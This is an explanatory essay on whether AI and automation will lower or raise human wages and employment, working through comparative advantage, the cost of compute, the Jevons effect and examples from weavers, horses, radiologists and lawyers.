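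Out-of-work benefits put a floor under wages without banning low pay. Someone who would lose $300 a week in benefits by taking a 40-hour job, and would spend another $100 on travel and childcare, would lose money in a job that pays less than $10 an hour. People can also refuse low pay because they have savings, a pension or a partner's income, or because their union has agreed not to accept it. One person's refusal makes little difference to the wage if plenty of others will take the job, so unions organise workers to refuse together.

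Where there is a wage floor, cheaper machines may leave people without work. Otherwise, they lower pay. One country can therefore report steady average wages because its lowest-paid workers have lost their jobs and are no longer counted, while another can report full employment because its workers have accepted pay cuts. This supports part of Herbert Simon's point that institutions set the level of employment.

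Wage floors can also encourage firms to use machines, which does not always hurt workers. Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* models an economy in which high wages lead firms to buy machines, which then raise wages. Monopoly power can stifle this growth because it lowers wages. In the Suffolk wool trade, for example, the merchants who set the rate together had less reason to look for a machine than merchants who had to outbid each other for spinners. A minimum wage could push such employers towards more productive methods.

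None of these wage floors works without enforcement. Britain had a minimum wage throughout the years when hand car washes spread. Their owners could undercut machine washes partly because inspectors rarely caught them paying illegally low wages. Machine washes had been able to compete with hand washes that paid their workers lawfully.

### When new machines raise wages in the long run

Some workers' pay can fall while average pay rises. Caselli and Manning (2019) show in *Robot arithmetic* that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. It raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and they find evidence that this condition holds.

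The reasoning depends on competition between firms. Suppose a product sells for $100 and takes two hours of work at $25 an hour plus $50 of machine hire. A new method takes one hour of work and $60 of machine hire, so at the old wage the product costs $85 to make, which leaves $15 of profit. Other firms want that profit. They can hire as many machines as they like at the same price, but the number of workers is limited, so they bid up the wage until it reaches $40 an hour and the profit is gone. Labour's share of the product's price has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, but the wage has risen by 60 per cent.

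If machines become more expensive, wages can fall instead. Suppose so many firms adopt the new method that hiring the same machines costs $80. That leaves only $20 for the hour of work, less than the original $25. Going back to the old method wouldn't help, because its machines would also cost a third more, leaving only about $17 for the hour. This is why Caselli and Manning's condition refers to the price of investment goods.

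The result also concerns average wages over the long run. If 90 workers gain $10 an hour and 10 lose $20, the average rises by $7. The ten may be spinners in their fifties, who won't benefit from gains that take thirty years to arrive.

The most doubtful assumption is that firms can get as much capital as they want without driving up its price, which leaves labour as the only scarce input. Simon's argument about wages also depends on it. The assumption is reasonable for spinning jennies, which a joiner can make from wood and iron, and probably for humanoid robots once several factories build them. It is less safe for AI, which needs chips, electricity and land for data centres, as Anthropic's shortage of servers in April 2026 showed. More chip factories and power stations can relieve such shortages in time, but nobody can make more land. If machines and people come to need the same scarce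 input, much of the gain from automation can go to whoever owns that input, and wages may fall even after every firm has adjusted.

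## Why people could still be hired if machines were better at everything

Economists often argue that people could still be worth hiring even if machines were better at every task, because a machine that is busy with one task can't do another at the same time.

### Noah Smith's argument

The economics blogger Noah Smith gave this reply its best-known form. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, and argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs:

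1. AI needs compute to work, and people don't.
2. However fast the supply of compute grows, it is finite at any moment.
3. Anyone who uses a unit of compute for one task gives up whatever it could have earned in its best other use. This is its opportunity cost.
4. Once AI can do everything, there will be more worthwhile uses for compute than compute to go round.
5. Owners of compute will therefore use it for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people.

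In one of his examples, an hour-long appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 to a patient, and one with a human doctor is worth $200. The compute for the AI appointment could instead produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Society does better if the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI appointment is worth five times as much to the patient.

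Smith thinks such jobs might pay very well, because a society with that much AI would be rich. If national income reached $10 million per person, he writes, rich people would happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. He says only that this is possible, and it depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people.

### Comparative advantage in a small firm

Smith's argument relies on comparative advantage. Suppose a firm has ten chip-hours and 40 hours of human labour available each day, and needs 40 person-hours of bookkeeping done. In an hour, one chip can produce designs worth $20 or do four person-hours of bookkeeping. In the same time, a person can produce designs worth $1 or do one person-hour of bookkeeping. The chip is 20 times as productive as the person at design but only four times as productive at bookkeeping.

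| Who keeps the books | Who designs | Value of the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | People | $40 |
| People | Chips | $200 |

The books get done either way, but the firm earns $160 more if people do them. Each hour of bookkeeping costs the firm $5 of lost design work if a chip does it, but only $1 if a person does. People therefore have a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, even though the chip is better at it.

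The bookkeeper could earn anywhere from $1 to $5 an hour. She won't accept less than $1, because she could earn that by designing. The firm won't pay more than $5, because a chip would then be cheaper. If there are more people than the bookkeeping requires, they compete for the work and the wage falls towards $1. If there are too few, chips do the remaining bookkeeping, and firms bid the wage up to $5.

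### The wage ceiling

If a machine can do a person's work equally well, an hour of that work is worth at most the cost of the chip-hours the machine would need to do it. For example, if a machine needs a quarter of a chip-hour to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and a chip-hour costs $20, the bookkeeper's hour is worth at most $5.

Now suppose manufacturers supply many more chips. Designers already have chips for the best projects, so owners put the extra ones to less valuable uses, until the best remaining use earns only $2 an hour and the ceiling falls to 50 cents. Better software also lowers the ceiling if it lets each chip do more bookkeeping.

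| Best remaining use of a chip-hour | Hours of bookkeeping a chip-hour replaces | Most a bookkeeper's hour can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 4 | $5.00 |
| $2 | 4 | $0.50 |
| $20 | 40 | $0.50 |
| $2 | 40 | $0.05 |

The ceiling can fall quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a ceiling of $5 would fall to about 38 cents in a year. The estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of automated bookkeeping may fall more slowly.

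When a person has to check the machine's work, human workers can earn more and still be cheaper than the machine. By Esposito and Zhang's condition, half an hour of checking for each hour of bookkeeping replaced would raise the wage below which people stay cheaper from $5 to $10 an hour.

### Why the price of compute already includes its other uses

An office manager can compare the cost of a bookkeeper with the cost of AI without knowing anything about design. In a competitive market, a chip-hour costs $20 because designers will pay $20 for it. Esposito and Zhang note that the price of compute responds to how all producers use it.

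The price of compute already reflects its other uses, because anyone with a better use for it would outbid the office and push the price up. Arguing that firms will keep a bookkeeper who costs more than AI at today's prices, because the compute has better uses, therefore counts the opportunity cost twice. That argument works only if the price is too low, for example because an AI company sells its service at a loss or rations it. Smith's argument amounts to a prediction that compute will stay expensive enough for people to compete with it.

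### Whether more chips would lower the price

Many readers told Smith that compute would become extremely cheap. He answered that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of compute rises "without limit".

In March 2024 the blogger Steve Newman emailed Noah Smith to ask why, if the aim is to maximise wealth, anyone would spend resources on feeding and housing human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith* records that Smith conceded the answer depends on technology. Smith's argument that people could still be hired needs something to limit compute without also limiting people. He suggested that this limit could be Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

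Rock's Law is weak support, because a factory that costs twice as much may also produce more than twice as much computing capacity. The relevant cost is that of supplying one more chip-hour. If the chip, the building and the electricity together cost $2 an hour, investors can profit from building more chips as long as the best remaining use earns more than $2 an hour, so they will keep building until it earns about $2. Growing demand keeps the price of a chip-hour above $2 only while builders can't keep up, or if something they need becomes scarcer.

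The supply of compute can't keep up with demand at the moment. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once, if the agents use the most advanced models. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 145 to 750 million full-time employees, far fewer than the world's workforce of more than three billion. With efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of agents. Smith's premise that compute is scarce is therefore reasonable for the next few years but much less certain after that.

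### Whether people could live on the wage

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a job pays enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of Africa, where about a fifth of people are undernourished and 78 per cent can't afford a healthy diet, even though nearly all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for Epoch AI, treats AI that can do all human work as an enormous increase in the supply of labour. Barnett uses the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in which each input adds less to output as it becomes more plentiful. The table applies this formula with illustrative weights of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital such as factories and railways, and 0.1 for land.

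| Labour, including AI | Capital | Wage, if it starts at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | $100 |
| 10 times as much | Unchanged | $40 |
| 10 times as much | 10 times as much | $79 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 times as much | $50 |

In the second row, wages fall because AI multiplies faster than the things workers use. Barnett thinks this could happen, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. In the last two rows, capital keeps up, but the amount of land is fixed.

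Better technology can offset the loss. In the third row, a 26 per cent improvement would bring the wage back to $100. Barnett accepts that AI may speed up invention enough to keep wages rising for many years, but argues that this can't last for ever. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows, scarce land and energy will push wages down.

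Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because when people couldn't afford food, the population shrank and labour became scarce, which raised wages again. If machines can do all the work, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the machines, even if people can't live on that. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

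Those odds are guesses, and the 30,000-year calculation is little help in predicting the next 20 years. The result over that period depends mainly on whether factories, power lines and new inventions keep pace with AI. His basic point doesn't depend on the odds, because comparative advantage doesn't stop the ceiling from falling below the cost of food.

Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. But those returns wouldn't help someone who owns nothing, unless a government or a charity gave them a share.

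### Competition for land and energy

Smith agrees that people would be in trouble if AI competed with them for the same resources. People don't need compute, but they do need energy, and data centre owners could bid up its price. His precedents for distant buyers outbidding local people include the farms that take most of the Colorado River's water and the cash crops that may have worsened a famine in nineteenth-century India.

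Suppose it takes an acre of land to grow one person's food, and a company would pay $8,000 a year to cover that acre with solar panels for a data centre. Food from that acre then has to sell for at least $8,000 a year, or the farmer will lease the land to the company. At the ceiling of 50 cents an hour, a bookkeeper who works 2,000 hours a year earns at most $1,000. She may still have a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but her pay wouldn't cover her food.

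When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added a preface recommending laws to stop AI from using too much of the energy and land that people need. He and Newman had already agreed on most of this in their emails. Either a natural limit on AI or a legal limit on the energy used by data centres would leave plenty of work for people. Governments could also share out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources, so that people wouldn't need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become very poor, though only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit, so the economic argument depends on politics.

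### When human help costs more than it saves

In the bookkeeping example, four hours of human work are as good as one chip-hour, but in some tasks extra hours can't make up for worse work. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman objects that a worse worker may waste valuable inputs. Nobody would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, however many operations the human could perform.

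Smith's doctor is in the same position. A patient needs one appointment, which is worth $1,000 with the AI and $200 with a human doctor. If the compute for the AI costs $2,000, the human doctor is the only sensible choice. If it costs $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human doctor can charge no more than $100. If it costs less than $800, the patient is better off with the AI even if the human doctor works for nothing.

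Newman also points out that explaining a task to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. Suppose the AI uses a tenth of a chip-hour to explain each hour of bookkeeping to a person and check the result. The bookkeeper then saves only 0.15 of a chip-hour instead of 0.25, which lowers her ceiling from $5 to $3. If explaining and checking take more than a quarter of a chip-hour, the firm gains nothing by hiring her. More expensive compute wouldn't help her, because explaining and checking would become more expensive too.

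Demirer and colleagues prove that the extra checks in a chain of tasks can similarly make AI the cheapest choice for a step, no matter how large a person's comparative advantage at it.

Some people, however, reduce the cost of working together. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a firm that uses AI will pay a worker as much as she saves it in machine costs, including savings from better teamwork. In one example, a copy of the AI costs 1 unit to run and does every task twice as well as a person, so a person's work on the tasks alone is worth 0.5. People won't take a job for less than 0.6. They are employed at first because they coordinate better than the AI. By the model's formula, they lose their jobs when the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.88. Their own score is 0.95, but that advantage is then too small to make up for being half as good at everything else.

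### The comparison with horses

The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but only about 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). Industrial growth at first created more work for horses, but then engines became good enough to replace them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that horse numbers have fallen since 1890 by 40 per cent worldwide and 90 per cent in Europe.

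Horses presumably always had a comparative advantage in something, since engines can't have been better by exactly the same factor at every task. They still lost their jobs, because a horse's work has to be worth at least as much as its upkeep. Smith explains that feed became cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and horses needed people to look after them. When the land and the people became worth more in other uses, owners stopped keeping horses.

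The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives three reasons why people differ from the horses that engines replaced. He argues that engines were close to a perfect substitute for horses because they were better by about the same factor at everything horses did. AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead at others, so people can specialise where the gap is small. People can also use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. And people own the machines, so they can spend the gains on things that other people make.

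The claim about perfect substitutes is the weakest of the three. To replace horses, engines only had to do every task for less than it cost to keep a horse, even if their advantage varied from task to task, and manufacturers could build engines faster than breeders could raise horses. Companies can copy AI faster still. Tabarrok himself accepts that AI could make the goods people produce so plentiful that their prices fall by more than human productivity rises.

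His second reason describes the past two centuries, in which machines such as tractors made workers more productive. But it assumes that new tools need people to use them, and an AI that can do every task can also drive the tractor. The third reason is the strongest because people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make the machines and vote for their own pensions. Shares and votes protect people as owners and citizens more than as workers, although demand for human-intrinsic goods would also keep some of them in paid work.

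*You are not a horse* counts people as replaced, as horses were, only if none of the money anyone spends reaches a human worker at any point in the supply chain. By that definition, full replacement is very unlikely. If 85 per cent of spending went to goods made entirely by machines, and workers received 30 per cent of the rest, the labour share would still be 4.5 per cent. But the test is so strict that even horses don't meet it, since people still keep and use them.

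Workers now receive about 53 per cent of American business output. If their share fell to 4.5 per cent, output would have to grow nearly twelvefold for their total pay to stay the same. At 10 per cent a year, that growth would take about 26 years.

### What wages become in Restrepo's model

Restrepo's model of an economy in which machines can do every task expresses the opportunity-cost argument mathematically. In the model's long run, someone who does the same work as machines earns the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute needed to replace her. This is the $5 case in the bookkeeping example, where chips and people do the same task. People who do work that machines don't do earn less than it would cost to automate that work, because otherwise firms would automate it.

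Comparative advantage doesn't always keep machines out of the tasks people do. The English economist David Ricardo, who made the principle famous, used an example with two countries and two goods. Some readers think he showed that both countries should specialise completely, but Restrepo points out that only one has to. If one country is much larger, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative price. In Restrepo's model, AI is the large country. Once the economy has enough chips to design far more than before, it also needs far more bookkeeping than people can do, so chips do both jobs.

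Restrepo's model also differs from Smith's account of the price of compute. When compute is the limiting factor, its price falls as the supply grows and settles above zero. Smith is therefore right that the opportunity cost of compute never disappears, but in this model it doesn't rise without limit, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing.

Suppose that replacing all human workers would take 100 units of compute, and that each unit adds $1 to output:

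| Compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but nearly all of the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

The labour share of income could take a long time to fall. By Restrepo's figures, eight billion human brains can perform between 80,000 and 8 million times as many operations a second as all the world's computers. If a machine needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, people would keep a large share of income until computing capacity had grown by a similar factor. But a machine may need much less, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain performs.

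### Why average wages could still rise

Restrepo also proves that total wages after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't be lower than before it. Suppose workers earned an average of $30 an hour before AGI and would earn $20 after it. A representative group of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as they did before, and produce $30 an hour each. The rest of the economy would lose only the $20 an hour that each of them had been adding, so total output would rise. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so this gain can't exist. The average wage after AGI must therefore be at least $30.

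Restrepo's result is about what average wages can buy, so it can hold even if a bookkeeper's wage falls to 50 cents. Bookkeepers can lose while other workers gain, and 50 cents might buy more than $5 did if prices fell far enough. But if everyone's wage bought less than before, people would be better off in the zone without AGI.

The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But a zone without AGI would have to outbid the AI economy for the farmland, energy and materials it needs. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin compare Restrepo's zone to a forest where anybody can cut wood. Benzell objects that a powerful AI might already have taken the wood. Newman raised the same problem, which is the main weakness of the result.

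Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That helps a farmer who owns her fields much more than someone who rents a flat. He also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all, so the result doesn't strictly imply that wages will stay above those of 2026, which already benefit from computers.

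Benzell still thought it 70 per cent likely that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today, and raised this to 71 per cent after discussing the paper. He put the chance of a very large fall in labour's share of income at over 90 per cent. Both can happen because workers can receive a smaller share of a much larger total income.

How that future arrives matters to people working now. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise smoothly if compute is the limiting factor, though some groups lose ground for a time as machines take over some of their tasks. If compute is plentiful and software is the limiting factor, wages change abruptly. Suppose electricians do the last task that machines can't do, and earn $200 an hour because everybody needs them. As soon as software can do that task, their wage drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them, perhaps $30 an hour. Smith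 acknowledges that wages also fall suddenly in a model by Korinek and Suh.

### If useful problems run out before compute does

Smith and Restrepo both assume there is always something worthwhile for another chip to do. The economist Luis Garicano drops this assumption in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025). He models an economy in which AI and people solve problems, and asks what happens if there are more chips than problems.

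If AI can work without a person, some chips stand idle, and the price of compute and the wage ceiling both fall to zero. Anybody who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a firm with customers or a hospital with patients. People who know more than the AI still work on the cases it can't solve.

If every problem instead needs a person somewhere, perhaps to take responsibility or do something by hand, everyone has a job and all of the income goes to workers. The pay of experts and beginners moves closer together, because expertise adds less when everybody has a very capable AI to help. One example is radiology, where some AI systems were beating radiologists on benchmarks by 2017. A person still has to handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility, and Garicano reports that demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs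 in 2025.

Problems needn't run out, because firms can create more. Someone has to turn a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt, by describing it, finding the data and arranging to check the answer. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and the AI solves 80 per cent of them, so each attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a problem costs $30, firms keep preparing them until every chip is in use, and they pay $50 for the compute used on each problem. People's time is then valuable because it saves compute. If preparation costs $80 or more, nobody creates new problems and the price of compute falls to zero.

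Garicano concludes that people would lose their work as horses did only if AI works on its own, there is more compute than problems to use it on, and new problems cost too much to prepare. So far, new uses for AI have more than offset the fall in the price of a given level of AI, since firms' total spending on it has risen. Compute also couldn't stay free for ever, because nobody would replace worn-out chips that earned nothing. But a glut of only a few years would be long enough to put many people out of work.

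### The American labour share in 2026

The fall in the US labour share might look like the start of Restrepo's long run. Workers received 52.8 per cent of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the official series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. They received 63.9 per cent in early 2000.

Most of the possible explanations have little to do with AI. Labour's share of income has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Some of the fall may come from owners reporting their pay as profit, which the tax rules encourage. *Roundup 86 unintended consequences* quotes research finding that when American companies convert to a legal form called an S corporation, their reported wages drop and their reported profits jump.

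AI may be responsible for some of the recent decline in the labour share. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was 1.6 per cent lower than a year before, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a fall about twice as fast as the average since 2000. Economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) attribute the fall to heavy investment in data centres, whose returns go mainly to shareholders, and to productivity gains that let firms put off hiring. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a falling labour share as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents.

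A falling labour share isn't a sure sign that machines are replacing workers, because the share can fall for many other reasons. For example, a chip company's large profits lower the labour share even if its customers haven't replaced any workers. Imas and colleagues cite research in which chatbots barely changed average earnings or hours, though it dates from before firms began using AI agents widely. They also cite studies in which employment of junior workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 8 to 19 per cent. Restrepo's result depends on machines being able to do all the essential work in the economy, but in 2026 they still can't reliably do some basic physical tasks, such as making a bed.

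## When cheaper output creates more work for people, and when it does not

A machine can make a product so much cheaper that the extra sales require more workers than the machine replaced. People who expect AI to create jobs for lawyers, accountants or programmers usually have this possibility in mind, and many of them cite William Stanley Jevons's 1865 book *The Coal Question*.

### What Jevons observed about coal

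In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would not make Britain's coal last longer. He called the hope that they would "wholly a confusion of ideas". As Chang recounts in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (2026), James Watt's engine burned less coal for the same work, but it brought steam power to industries that couldn't afford it before, and coal use per head rose. Economists now speak of a Jevons effect when people use a resource more efficiently and total use of it rises, because demand for the output grows by more than the resource used per unit falls.

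Jevons also saw that some owners would keep a wasteful engine because an efficient one cost more to buy and maintain. He described the choice as "one of capital against current expenditure", in a passage included in the online collection *Quotes, data and comments*. A mill that ran its engine for a few hours a week had little reason to buy an efficient one, just as a warehouse with a single shift has little reason to buy a Digit robot.

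The Jevons effect is less common than its fame suggests. Energy economists use the term "rebound" for the share of an expected saving that people cancel out by using more, and a Jevons effect is a rebound of more than 100 per cent. Chang cites a 2016 review in which Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner put the rebound at 20 to 40 per cent in typical cases, with another 20 to 30 per cent for oil because of changes in its price. Even at the top of both ranges, an engine that needs 10 per cent less fuel still lowers total fuel use by 3 per cent. Steve Sorrell, who surveyed the evidence for the UK Energy Research Centre in 2007, concluded that Jevons effects may be rare.

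### The condition for the same effect in labour

Suppose a product sells for $100, all of which pays wages, and a machine halves the labour needed to make it. Employment then holds steady only if sales double. That depends on how far the price falls and on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. If the elasticity is ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power ε.

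| Price with the machine | Price elasticity of demand | Units sold (100 before) | Workers (100 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| $50 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| $50 | 1.5 | 283 | 141 |
| $75 | 1.5 | 154 | 77 |
| $75 | 2.41 | 200 | 100 |

If the machine is free and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price halves. Employment rises by 41 per cent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29 per cent if it is 0.5. If the machine costs half of what it saves, the price falls only to $75. Employment drops by 23 per cent even with an elasticity of 1.5, and keeping every worker would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

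If labour per unit and price fall to fractions *a* and *b* of their old levels, employment rises only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than ln(1/*a*) / ln(1/*b*). This threshold is 1 when price and labour fall in the same proportion, and higher when the price falls by less. The price may fall by less because the machine is expensive, the seller keeps some of the saving as profit, or wages were only part of the price.

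The last of these matters a lot for software. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes the common fear that if one programmer can do the work of five, companies will dismiss 80 per cent of their programmers, and the hope that cheaper software will attract many new buyers. If programmers' pay is the whole price of a custom program, an elasticity just above 1 is enough to keep them all employed. But if their pay is a fifth of the price of a software subscription, and the rest covers sales staff, servers and profit, the price falls by only 16 per cent. Sales would still have to quintuple to keep them all employed, which would require an elasticity of about 9.

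A firm may adopt AI even if it is only slightly cheaper than people. A machine that halves the labour needed to make a $100 product but saves only $1 will hardly change sales, so nearly half of the jobs disappear. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines like this "so-so technologies". Workers may therefore lose more when a machine is barely cheaper than human labour than when it is far cheaper.

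### When no human task remains

Once machines do all the work of making a product, growth in demand for it adds no human work. The next table keeps the elasticity at 1.5 and assumes that machines do the work they take over at a tenth of the human cost.

| Share of the original work that people still do | Price | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | $55 | 245 | 123 |
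| 20% | $28 | 675 | 135 |
| 10% | $19 | 1,207 | 121 |
| 1% | $10.90 | 2,779 | 28 |
| None | $10 | 3,162 | 0 |

Sales rise in every row, but employment peaks when people still do about a fifth of the work and then collapses. Someone who saw only the first three rows would predict a long hiring boom. Coal never reached the last row in Jevons's time because even the best steam engine burned some. Workers reach it only if machines can do every task the product involves and neither the customer nor the law requires a person.

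### Why employment in textiles, steel and cars rose and then fell

Demand can also stop responding to lower prices long before machines do everything. In *AI and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen found that employment in each of the American textile, steel and car industries grew for decades while machines rapidly raised output per worker, then fell while output per worker kept rising rapidly. Automation alone can't explain both the growth and the decline. Bessen's explanation is that lower prices greatly increased demand at first, but came to have little effect as customers' wants were met.

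During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth in America, yet the number of weavers grew, so mills must have sold more than fifty times as much cloth. Population growth helped, but each person also bought far more cloth, because many Americans owned very few clothes at the start of the century.

In Bessen's model, people have many possible uses for a product and buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price. A price cut brings many new uses within reach when the price is high, but few are left when it is already low. The table shows this with an invented town that would take 100 shirts a week if they were free and buys one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Labour is the only cost, at $22.50 an hour.

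| Labour in each shirt | Price | Shirts sold a week | Hours of work a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $90 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 hours | $45 | 55 | 110 |
| 1 hour | $22.50 | 78 | 78 |
| 30 minutes | $11.25 | 89 | 44 |
| 15 minutes | $5.63 | 94 | 24 |

Halving the labour needed to make a shirt nearly triples employment the first time but cuts it by almost half the last time. To predict how AI will affect an occupation, we therefore need to know how much of its output people already have. Cheaper tax preparation doesn't lead people to file more returns. But people who can't afford a lawyer might hire one if the price fell, just as the town bought more shirts when they became cheaper than $90.

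The industries Bessen studied also took generations to pass through these stages, so many workers had time to retire before the decline. If AI cuts the cost of a service in a few years, employment in that service could rise and fall within a single career.

### Jobs that appear somewhere else

Cheaper output can also create work outside the industry that became more efficient. In the first table, customers with an elasticity of 0.5 buy 141 units at $50 and spend about $7,070, down from $10,000. They can spend the other $2,930 on restaurant meals or holidays. If all of that money went to wages at the old rate, it would pay for 29 workers, as many as the machine replaced. If half of it went to landlords and the owners of machines, it would pay for about half as many.

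Total employment can therefore hold up without a Jevons effect, as it did when food became cheap and most farm work disappeared. The difference matters to workers, because a weaver can keep weaving if there is a Jevons effect, but if the new jobs are in restaurants, she has to become a cook or a waiter, perhaps in another town and on lower pay.

New tasks also create work, even when prices don't fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement and distinguish it from displacement and from the productivity effect, which includes both the Jevons effect and the spending elsewhere. For example, lawsuits used to involve boxes of paper, but once companies kept millions of emails, law firms needed specialists to manage the search through them.

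The amount of work that new tasks create has varied. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks raised American labour demand by 0.47 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, almost exactly offsetting the loss from automation. Chang cites this as grounds for optimism about lawyers. Over the next thirty years, by the same estimates, new tasks raised labour demand by only about 0.35 per cent a year, while automation reduced it by about 0.7 per cent. Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, but Esposito and Zhang calculate from the same data that titles added since 2000 accounted for only about 10 per cent.

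### Radiologists

Optimists often cite radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon do better. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, 4 per cent more than the year before. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48 per cent higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35 per cent over that decade, so the real increase was about a tenth.

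Demand for scans grew when reading them became quicker. Mousa describes how American hospitals switched from film to digital images in the 2000s. Radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Insurers paid for most of these scans, so patients and doctors were probably responding more to faster results than to lower prices.

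Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Software that read every image perfectly would free about a third of their working week, and a doctor still has to take legal responsibility for the report.

The combination of growing demand and tasks that people still do explains the record figures well. Whether AI caused that growth is much less clear, because the number of scans was rising long before hospitals bought the software.

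### Lawyers

Chang, a research fellow at New York University's law school, offers the fullest case that AI will increase the amount of legal work. Low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid. The organisations it supports turn away about half of the requests they receive. Chang expects many of these people to become clients as legal work gets cheaper. Past technology also raised standards. After the Lexis database made case law quicker to search in 1973, lawyers searched more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours. Word processors made legal documents longer.

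The argument about unmet need is good evidence that more people would get help, but weaker evidence that more lawyers would have jobs. Chang accepts that a poor family may be unable to pay even $25 an hour rather than $250, and so expects the new demand to come through legal aid clinics with fixed budgets. If AI cut the hours, and so the labour cost, of defending a tenant by 80 per cent, a clinic could help five times as many tenants with the same staff. A fixed budget amounts to a demand elasticity of exactly 1, so the extra cases would use up all the hours saved. If the clinic had to pay for the AI from the same budget, it would employ slightly fewer people.

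The precedents of Lexis and word processing have a similar weakness, because in the 1970s a person had to read the extra cases and write the extra pages. An AI agent can do the extra reading, so higher standards may now mean more computing and only a little more human work. Lawyers gain hours of work to the extent that somebody has to check the result or argue the case in court.

Chang's other precedent is the cash machine. Between 1988 and 2004, the average American urban bank branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, and cheaper branches encouraged banks to open 43 per cent more of them. Together, these changes imply about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches. Chang also reports that total teller employment grew by about 123,000 between 1999 and 2009, but many things besides the cash machine affected the number of branches in those years. The number of teller jobs has since fallen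 as customers moved to banking by phone.

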